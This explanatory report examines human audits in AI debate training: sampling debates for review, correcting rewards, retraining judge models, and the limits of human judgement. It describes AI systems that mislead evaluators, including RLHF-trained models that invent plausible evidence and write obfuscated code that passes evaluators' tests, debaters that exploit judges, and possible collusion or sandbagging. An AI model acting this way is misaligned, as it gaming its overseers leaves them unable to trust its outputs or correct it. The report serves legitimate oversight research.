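An auditor can also see an exploit without recognising it. An exploit in 1% of debates raises the disagreement rate by at most one percentage point, which is about the standard error of the estimate after the entire run, so the rate alone would not reveal it. Somebody has to read the debates and notice that several odd verdicts share a pattern, which is how researchers discovered the critic that condemned every proposal. If auditors recognise the exploit only half the time, a 95% chance of catching it takes 600 audits instead of 300.

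UK AISI also expects auditors to struggle to concentrate when they are looking for rare failures and nearly everything they read is fine, according to *Cognitive Science*, its agenda of open research problems. An auditor of this run would read about nine debates with a sound verdict for each one with a faulty verdict, and a hundred debates for each appearance of the rare exploit.

### Random audits or unsure verdicts?

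It seems wasteful to spend human time on verdicts that the judge was sure of. Zrnic and Candès show that the ideal sampling probability for each case is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on that case. Since nobody knows the errors in advance, they use the model's uncertainty instead. The correction still works on average if each debate has its own sampling probability p.

How much this helps depends on how well the judge's confidence predicts its errors. Suppose the judge gives its chosen winner a 60% probability in a fifth of the debates, and people disagree with it on 30% of these. In the rest it gives its chosen winner 99%, and people disagree on 5%. The overall disagreement rate is still 10%, and 40% of the errors are confident ones. The table compares four ways to distribute the 1,024 audits.

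| How the developer picks debates | Audits of unsure verdicts | Audits of confident verdicts | Added variance per debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 205 | 819 | 4.9 |
| In proportion to the true error size | 389 | 635 | 4.1 |
| In proportion to the judge's stated uncertainty | 931 | 93 | 18 |
| Half at random, half by stated uncertainty | 568 | 456 | 4.6 |

Even perfect knowledge of the judge's error rates would reduce the noise by only a sixth. Using the judge's stated confidence to decide which verdicts people check makes the noise almost four times as large, because people then check confident verdicts so rarely that each error found among them has to count for about 440 others. This outcome is likely, since language models tend to be overconfident. An exploit that appears in 1% of debates and always leaves the judge certain would have a 31% chance of never being checked during the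 run, whereas random sampling would find it about ten times on average.

Zrnic and Candès recommend mixing in random sampling, with an even split as their default when labels arrive one at a time. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) show why in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. On survey data about presidential approval, picking respondents by a poorly trained model's uncertainty gave less precise estimates than picking them at random. Their method estimates how informative the uncertainty scores are and sets the mix of uncertainty-based and random sampling accordingly. In theory, with enough data, it does no worse than either approach alone.

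Training probably makes confident errors more common. If the reward is the share of eight judge votes a debater wins, an argument that fools the judge all eight times gets a higher reward than one that splits the votes, so training favors arguments that lead to unanimous errors. A search guided by the judge's uncertainty misses these errors.

Some systems go further and never send the model's confident verdicts to people. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind call this combination of separate human and model labels hybridisation. It improved accuracy in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), where a model checked 1,918 factual sentences and its confidence was measured as the share of 50 sampled answers that agreed. The model was right 87.7% of the time and groups of people 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the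 model was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%, so giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This was possible because the model's confidence was fairly well calibrated. Eight votes per debate would give a developer a similar measure of confidence, since a five-to-three split signals doubt.

Shi and colleagues found no such gain on harder material. Across 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, choosing between the human and the model answer by confidence did 0.3 points worse on average than always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall. Always choosing correctly between them would have gained more than ten points, because people were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions. The confidence scores did not show which questions those were.

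*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a gate that accepts a model's verdict when the model is confident and otherwise escalates the case. Choosing the threshold with 384 labelled examples instead of 96 cut the typical share of escalated cases from 32% to 13%. This saves a great deal of human work, but the gate accepts every error the model makes with a stated probability above the threshold. In the correction formula, the audit probability p is zero for those debates, so auditing other debates cannot correct these errors.

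A second model is a poor substitute for missing human audits. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested general language models on the 84 cases where a specialised scoring model had made its most confident mistakes. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected by chance.

### Retraining the judge on current debates

Human verdicts can also be used to train the judge. The usual procedure is to pause, have people judge some of the latest debates, fine-tune the judge on the old and new verdicts, and resume training the debaters against the updated judge. Unlike the reward correction, this can change the verdict on any debate and adds no noise. But it doesn't guarantee that the judge will improve, because the judge may learn the wrong lesson from a few examples, or nothing.

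Christiano's team collected human comparisons throughout training in 2017, and in 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made this routine for a chat assistant. About once a week they deployed the newest version, had people compare its answers, and retrained the reward model and then the assistant. With the same total amount of data, people preferred the assistant whose training included the fresh comparisons. The reward model scored answers without an opponent criticizing them, so the result does not show how fast a critic would find the flaws in each new judge.

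A budget of 1,024 verdicts allows ten updates of about 100 verdicts each. Each update is small compared with the 1,611 transcripts on which Arnesen's team first tuned its judge. Refitting the judge's temperature takes far fewer verdicts, but it never changes which side wins, so it cannot remove an exploit. To remove one, the judge needs examples of it, and if the exploit appears in 1% of debates, 1,024 random audits contain about ten. Once the auditors have spotted an exploit, the developer can search the other transcripts for it and ask people to judge the matches.

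Importance weighting can make old verdicts more useful. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses it to refit reward models during training. Each old example gets a weight equal to its probability under the current model divided by its probability when people labelled it. Suppose a style of argument made up 5% of the old transcripts but makes up 40% of current debates. Each old transcript in that style then counts 8 times, and each of the others 0.63 times. The uneven weights make the 1,611 transcripts only about as informative as 450 equally weighted ones. Weighting can't help with a style that never appeared in the old transcripts. For example, the human debaters in such a collection probably never impersonated the judge, so only new verdicts could train a judge to handle that trick.

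A developer who wants both to retrain the judge and to correct the reward needs separate human verdicts for each. Pham and colleagues point out that if the judge has trained on the same labels that supply the corrections, it reproduces them, so h − f shrinks towards zero and the correction disappears. The judge would look nearly perfect on the audited debates but be as wrong as before on the others. Setting aside half of the audits for measurement would solve this, but it would raise the standard error on a 10% disagreement rate from 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points.

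Zrnic and Candès avoid the split by comparing each new label with the prediction of the current model, which has never seen that label, before using it for training. In debate training, each human verdict would first correct the reward for its step and then join the judge's training data. If updating the judge cut its disagreement with humans from 10% to 5%, the variance added by the correction would fall from 4.9 to 2.45.

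Kenton and colleagues doubt that updating the reward model is a lasting solution. They expect debate to be more likely to work as models become more capable, because the critic that helps the judge improves along with the debater. They do not compare debate with an updated judge, and a developer could use both. The critic might make each human verdict more informative by pointing the auditor to the disputed step, and new verdicts could teach the judge to disregard the critic's bluffs.

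### When to stop or change the rules

A developer can set a disagreement rate at which training stops. With about 102 audits in every ten steps and a normal rate of 10%, about ten disagreements are expected. If training stops at 17, a judge that has not changed will trigger a false stop in about 2.5% of ten-step periods, or in nearly one run out of four. If the true rate rises to 20%, there is about an 83% chance that training stops within the next full period. A lower threshold would catch more real problems but also stop more healthy runs.

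Comparing the judge's acceptance rate with the human one can give a clearer warning. In Wang's experiment, the frozen judge came to accept 90% of the answers while only 59% were correct. If people had reliably judged 102 of those debates, they would have found a gap of about 30 points. A developer without known answers should look for reward that rises while human acceptance stays flat. This pattern won't appear if the same arguments also fool people, because human acceptance will rise with the reward.

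When an alarm goes off, the developer can return to a version of the debaters saved before the disagreement rose. Continuing from the latest version with a repaired judge is riskier, because the debaters may already have picked up a habit they would have to unlearn. After any change of rules or judge, the old disagreement rate no longer applies, and the developer needs about 100 new audits to estimate the new one to within three percentage points. Rewards from before and after the change are not comparable, so a drop in reward may mean only that the new judge is stricter.

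### People as designers and auditors

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar division of labour in their blog post. Once models judge the training of other models, people would "design the rules governing the debate, perform audits of the results", and improve the protocol based on what they find, rather than evaluate the AI's outputs directly. Kenton and colleagues do not say how many audits this takes or how to choose which results to audit.

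*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al.) notes that methods for repairing the faults of machine labels often bring human experts back in to write rubrics or select data. An hour of that work can affect every verdict in a run, whereas an hour spent judging covers six debates in the run of 51,200.

DeepMind's limit on the length of critiques is an example of such a rule. Human audits could have revealed the need for it almost immediately. If people accept 70% of proposals but a critic without a limit gets the judge to reject nearly all of them, people would disagree with the judge in about seven of the ten audits in a single step.

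Choosing between similar rules would take many more verdicts. Adding a critic raised the DeepMind proposer's peak accuracy by about 2.1 points. To detect a difference of that size at two standard errors from human verdicts alone, people would have to judge about 3,500 answers from each version, nearly 1,200 hours of work in total at ten minutes per answer. Prediction-powered inference with a judge that disagrees with people 10% of the time would roughly halve that work. With 1,024 verdicts, a team could discover that a rule had failed badly, but it could not tell a good rule from a slightly better one.

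## What if the human verdicts are wrong?

Audits, reward corrections and retraining all treat the human verdict as the truth. If people accept a wrong answer, its corrected reward averages 1, the score they would have given it, and a judge retrained on their verdicts learns to accept similar answers. Calibration has the same limit, because a judge that matches people perfectly is wrong whenever they are. The developer cannot find these errors by comparing the judge with people, since the two agree. How much these errors harm training depends on whether people err at random or systematically.

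### Errors that more people can fix

People make random errors when they misread a line or lose concentration, and another person judging the same debate will probably not make the same error. If each person is wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is wrong 22% of the time with three people, 16% with five, and 10% with nine.

If a false argument persuades 70% of the people who read it, a majority vote of nine people is wrong 90% of the time. Adding people makes the wrong verdict more likely, so a debater that has found the argument wins with it more often.

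Majority votes are rarely an efficient use of human verdicts in training, even when errors are random, because training already averages over many verdicts. A person who errs at random 30% of the time has a Youden's J of 0.4, so by the 1/J² rule a developer needs about six of their verdicts for each verdict from a perfect judge. A majority of nine such people has a J of 0.8 and needs only 1.6 debates, but at nine verdicts per debate that is 14 verdicts. Having each person judge a different debate is more than twice as efficient. A majority vote is useful when the developer needs to know whether one particular verdict was right, for example when checking a suspected exploit.

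Buhl and colleagues likewise expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered two such errors. One was belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion seems true. "All plants need water, and roses need water, so roses are plants" sounds valid to many people, although the same reasoning would prove that dogs are plants. In a debate, belief bias favors the side that defends what the judge already believes. This may partly explain why Khan's judges, who had no earlier opinion about the stories, were right far more often than Carro's, about half of whom began with a false belief.

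The other worry was that people would lose track of long arguments. Irving and colleagues answer that most long arguments are long because they cover many branches, while a debate follows only one. The judge still has to understand the point where that branch ends, and a debating model can learn to make that point hard to understand.

### Training a model to persuade people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen without anyone intending it, though in models far weaker than today's. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model that imitates human ratings scores a model's answers. They then had people check answers from before and after training. No opponent criticised the answers, so the setup resembles consultancy.

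On reading comprehension, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether the model had chosen the right one of two answers. They could see its argument and the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. On programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests on it.

For reading comprehension, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on the same kind of question and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

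| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. In the worst case, people ended up less reliable than a coin toss.

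The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often when it defended a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people stopped trying to follow it and relied on tests. Wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a person wrote, although the model had no access to those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test set and every test the evaluator tried, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

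Several checks support the result. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after training, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people cannot explain it. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers. Training on known answers instead improved correctness, and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

For debate training, the most worrying part is that the models trained on an imitation of human judgement, never on the evaluators' own verdicts, and what they learned still carried over to real people. A developer who audited these runs with the same evaluators would have seen approval rise by 6 to 14 points and concluded that training was working. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem with a classifier based on the model's internal activations. It almost perfectly recognised a model that other researchers had deliberately trained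 to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on programs from their own model.

The evaluators had three minutes, but a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could judge these questions well if they had longer. On this task, the model had learned to exploit the time limit as much as any lasting human bias.

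Later work, including Wang's runs with a frozen judge, has found the same pattern with model judges. The newer studies with human judges, such as Rahman's and Carro's, found that debate made the judges more accurate, but the debaters had not been trained to win. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained debaters by reinforcement learning and then tested whether people could still judge them correctly.

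### How well the 2018 remedies hold up

Irving and colleagues suggested that developers could improve human judging with majority votes, better instructions, and more weight for skilled or confident judges.

Wen's programming data give a rough idea of how much majority votes can help. Two people's verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63, but one person's verdict correlated with the truth at only 0.49. If people had erred independently, their verdicts would have correlated with each other at only about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, so people tended to misjudge the same programs. Averaging nine such people would raise the correlation with the truth to about 0.60, and no number of people could raise it above 0.62. If their errors were independent, averaging nine people would raise it to 0.86.

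There is less evidence on instructions. The 2018 paper's example instruction is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Wen's team trained its evaluators on warm-up examples, checked their skill, and paid them more for correct decisions, up to $9 for a confident correct verdict on a program. Their error rates still rose, so poor motivation was not the problem. Instructions may help more against a known trick. For example, a judge who knows that debaters invent quotations can check each one against the source.

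If people err independently, their votes should be weighted by skill, in proportion to ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is each person's accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better judge outweighs five of the weaker ones.

Judges' skill is hard to measure without known answers. Khan's team chose its judges partly for their agreement with one another. This helps exclude careless judges, but it cannot exclude a shared bias, because people who make the same mistake agree. A developer can instead measure accuracy on questions with known answers, but a person who is good at spotting bugs may be no better than others at judging a research plan.

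Confidence was a useful guide to whether a verdict was right in the debate experiments of Khan's and Carro's teams, but Wen's results suggest that training can make it less reliable. After a model was trained with RLHF, people marked more of its wrong answers to reading questions as correct with 100% confidence. The pay scheme discouraged evaluators from answering 50%, so their confidence figures are not true probabilities. Still, a developer who gave more weight to confident verdicts would have given more weight to some of the errors that training had produced.

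### Tolerating a limited share of errors

A developer who cannot remove systematic errors could instead design the debate to tolerate some of them. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones.

In this proposal, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Before the debate continues, Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as ones where people are unreliable. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of all questions, weighted by how often each kind comes up. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the human answer with any answer he likes. When both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only if she has an argument that would survive errors on any set of questions within that limit.

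Suppose ε is 1%, so Bob can mark at most 1% of questions, and Alice wants to show that a drug lowers blood pressure. If she rested the claim on a single human judgement about one trial, Bob would mark that question and reverse the answer. If three kinds of evidence each prove the claim separately, Bob has to mark all three. When each kind makes up 0.4% of questions, that would take 1.2%, so Alice wins.

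Bob can also block true statements that have only one line of support, even when the human answer was right. A larger ε therefore protects against more human errors but reduces what Alice can prove.

The fraction of questions people get wrong also depends on which questions the developer counts. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily receive, but debaters learn to steer debates towards questions that favour them. If 40% of the final questions in trained debates came from that 1%, people would be wrong on at least 40% of all final questions. Irving notes that a developer can always observe which questions trained debaters put to people, but it remains an assumption that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

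A rule that covers every possible question is too large to write down, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, to decide whether to reject each question. Cliff starts from the same saved state each time, which prevents it from adapting the rule to the question at hand. The developer can test Cliff on a sample of questions, without human judging, to check that the rejections stay below ε. But Cliff has to work out before the debate which kinds of question people get wrong, which could be very hard. Irving does not know how to let Cliff develop the rule as the debate proceeds.

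### How could anyone know the share?

Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on the proposal, asked how a developer could choose ε. An experiment can measure human errors only on questions with known answers, and debate is meant for questions whose answers are unknown.

Dai also offered a pessimistic analogy. Suppose the question is whether a particular computer program ever stops running, and the developer counts errors across all possible programs. The answers that matter for this program are such a small share of the total that Bob could reverse all of them and stay within the limit. Similarly, if the collection in the drug example included everything anyone might ask, all the questions about this drug would make up far less than 1% of it, and even three independent lines of evidence would not help Alice.

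Irving's reply gives two ways to choose ε. One is to check ordinary verdicts against better answers, which a developer can get for some questions by spending more, for example on a team of experts who take much longer. If the two differ on 6 of 300 sampled questions, ordinary verdicts are wrong on roughly 2%. This requires knowing which questions to sample, which Irving calls hard, and it misses any error that the experts share.

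The other way is to raise ε until the AI stops making progress on the work the developer wants, such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing". It gives as much protection as possible while still letting the AI make progress, which may be more or less than human error requires. The reply does not address the analogy with computer programs.

Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, objected that a single error rate is too simple a model of people. They make more mistakes when tired, rushed or faced with questions too hard for them, and manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. An ε measured on calm experts with untrained debaters could therefore be too low for the same experts late in a training run.

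### How many human judgements the theory requires

Theorists have also studied how few judgements people need to give if those judgements are correct. The 2018 theorem allowed debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a form of debate in which an honest debater does only about as much work as carrying out the whole argument step by step, and can still beat a dishonest opponent with far more computing power.

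The debater writes out the full argument in steps that a person could check, the opponent points to a faulty step, and a person judges it. If every step has a definite answer, the number of human judgements needed doesn't depend on the argument's length. But if people would split on a question, say 60 to 40, the number grows with K², where K measures how strongly the conclusion responds to small shifts in those proportions. This is because detecting a shift of 1/K in a proportion takes roughly K² answers. With K = 10, one debate could need on the order of a hundred judgements.

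Writing everything out is a heavy burden, since a model that submits a change to a large program would have to document why every part of it works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that explore only one branch. These debates have their own weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the claim is false. The dishonest one splits the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these assertions must be wrong, but finding it would mean factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The opponent has to guess which range to challenge and will probably guess wrong. A person could then judge the final question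 correctly and still reward the false claim.

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent does not have to find the flaw. The debate goes through these steps:

1. Alice, the prover, states an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the statement in question is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the statement into smaller claims.
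3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims. A random draw from these new probabilities decides how much Alice gains or loses.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 on it, starting from the probability Bob has just given it.
5. In the last round, a person's judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

If one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will usually pick a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is only 10 points too low, so she gains little from hiding the flaw.

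Each debate needs a person only in the last round, but training may need many debates before the result is clear. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, that is 1/64, while the human judgement can change the reward by up to one point. If rewards vary by about half a point between debates, reducing the standard error to 1/64 takes roughly a thousand debates.

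The sensitivity ρ is the chance that the conclusion changes divided by the chance of an error in each supporting claim. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies found this. If 50 of the 200, picked at random, were flawed, the majority would disappear. Each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being flawed and the conclusion a 100% chance of failing, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all 100 of its claims to hold, ρ is 100.

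A low ρ limits the effect of random human errors. If people are wrong at random on 1% of the final questions and ρ is 4, at most 4% of the claims one level up are wrong, and at most 16% of those two levels up. A low ρ does not protect against errors that people make every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as the ground truth, so if everyone misjudges a certain kind of final question, the debater who agrees with them is rewarded.

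The theorem also assumes that Alice can answer every smaller claim the debate might reach. When an argument is too sensitive or relies on claims she cannot answer, Bob can still win against a false statement, but Alice may lose when defending a true one. The paper's July 2026 revision fixes an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier version's definition of sensitivity. Guan and Hou's trained agents either exploited the estimator or conveyed no information, which suggests that the theory's assumptions are hard to meet in practice.

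### Human input in a safety case

Buhl and colleagues argue that a developer would have to prove that human input is good before relying on debate. Their safety case for an AI research agent, a structured argument that the system is safe to use, includes this as one of three key assumptions. The other two are that the debate protocol avoids obfuscated arguments and that there is assurance the debaters are not deliberately holding back in training.

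The assumption is that systematic errors stay within a limit, both for people and for the model judge that imitates them. To check the people, a developer could run trial debates on questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and count the mistakes. Buhl's team argues that this might not be enough, because people who judge maths well may judge other subjects badly, and on questions without known answers a developer can look only for biases that somebody has already thought of. Nobody knows how low the systematic error needs to be.

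The model judge could also misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. A developer might show through testing that the judge is incapable of this, but Buhl's team is unsure whether that argument would work for a capable judge.

If the training signal contains systematic errors, the case's bound on total loss gains a second term that grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision no longer shrinks towards zero. At an error rate of 2%, about 20 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong however long training continues. The team assumes each of these could do the maximum harm possible from a single decision.

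As an extra check, the design has the developer run several debates about each of the agent's research papers and use only the papers that pass all of them. If a flawed paper has an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing three is 0.1%. But if it passes because the simulated judges share a bias, three debates are barely more likely to catch it than one.

For these reasons, Buhl's team restricts the agent to questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgements, where it expects more human bias. It still considers good human input one of the hardest parts of the argument. Its suggestions include better tools for judges, better selection of judges, and protocols that let debaters block questions that people tend to get wrong. Irving's 2025 proposal is a version of the last suggestion.

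### Yudkowsky and Irving on human error

In August 2026, Irving debated the wider prospects for AI safety with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In their 90-minute debate at the ILIAD III conference (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot make superhuman AI safe. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

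In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that people who rate AI outputs make regular, predictable errors. The most accurate model of their ratings therefore predicts the errors as well, and an AI that maximises those ratings will seek out the situations in which people are wrong. On this view, calibrating a judge more closely to people makes the problem worse, because the judge then reproduces their mistakes more accurately.

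Irving's 2025 proposal allows for systematic human errors, but it assumes that they affect only a small share of the questions that matter and that an opponent can identify enough of them in advance. Yudkowsky's argument casts doubt on the first assumption, because a stronger optimiser steers more debates to the questions that people get wrong. Irving can reply that the opponent, Bob, also becomes stronger and that his reward depends on spotting those questions. But Bob gains nothing by exposing an error that favours his own side.
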